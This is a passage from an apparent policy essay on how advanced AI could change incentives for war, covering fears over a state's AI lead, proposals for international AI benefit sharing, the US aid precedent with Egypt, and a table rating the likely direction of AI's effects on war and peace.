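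Other sceptics doubt that any lead would last. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear weapons even from superintelligent AI, and others expect espionage to quickly erase a lead. If they are right, a lagging state has less reason to fight early. But Rendall and colleagues point out that unjustified fears of a first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis. A leading state that expected to lose its advantage within a year might also be tempted to use it while it could.

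Sharing the gains would address the fear more directly, if the promise to share were believable. According to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), states could share the resources for building AI (such as computing power), access to finished systems, or money from company profits or taxes. One purpose would be to reduce racing, and states could make the benefits conditional on following safety rules. Dennis and colleagues note that the market might spread the benefits anyway, and warn that competing interests could block a deal and that sharing could put dangerous systems in more hands. Powerful states might also use the benefits to coerce the recipients, which is another form of weaponized interdependence.

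Sharing money or chips with a rival involves a trade-off. Money does little to strengthen the rival directly, but the payer can stop sending it after pulling far ahead. Chips are harder to take back, which makes the promise to share more believable, but they could also help the rival overtake. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* suggests a compromise in which countries exchange checked results instead of the underlying assets. For example, two governments' AI agents could work on a vaccine together without revealing their genetic data to each other. This might work for medicine, but neither side would learn much from it about the other's military research.

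Most of the proposals also concern relationships other than the dangerous one between the United States and China. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, describes benefit sharing mainly as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI. One proposal it covers would also have certified states restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, so that market access would reward states that joined. The United States and China would provide these benefits, and *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) observes that their rivalry already influences how AI's benefits spread.

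Paying states to keep the peace has a precedent. *The Economic Dividends of Peace* (2025), a study of Egypt after its peace with Israel, lists larger transfers from abroad among the possible economic benefits of peace. The United States has given Egypt more than $1 billion in military aid in most years since, and Egypt and Israel have not fought another war. But the money came from a stronger third country that both sides wanted to please. The United States and China have no such patron, so each would have to trust the other to keep paying.

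The table gives the likely effect of AI on each channel. The confidence column refers to the direction of the effect, not its size.

| Channel | Older finding | Expected direction under AI | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth lost in a war | Costlier wars leave more room for a settlement, but leaders accepted heavy losses in 1914 | More restraint, if leaders believe in the growth and expect a war to stop it | Moderate |
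| Trade lost in a war | More trade between two states goes with fewer disputes, though the size of the effect and its cause are in dispute | Less restraint if automation replaces imports, perhaps after a period of greater dependence on chip suppliers | Low |
| Profit from seizing industry | Ruthless occupiers profited from industrial economies, but dispersed, skilled production is probably harder to exploit | Little profit from advanced chip plants, unclear for fully automated industry | Moderate for chip plants, low for the rest |
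| Gain from wrecking or stealing a rival's technology | Victors have long removed machinery and denied resources to enemies | More temptation to sabotage, and theft of model weights as a substitute for conquest | Moderate |
| Financial signals of resolve | Case studies found little sign that they explain peace | Louder signals from private AI firms, weaker ones from state-owned firms | Low |
| Taxpayers and business lobbies | Governments with income of their own sometimes fight more, especially revolutionary oil states | Less restraint if a few firms or the state receive most of the income | Low to moderate |
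| Shifts in power | Declining states may fight early, and German fear of Russia contributed to war in 1914 | More danger, unless leads prove short or defence proves much stronger than attack | Moderate |
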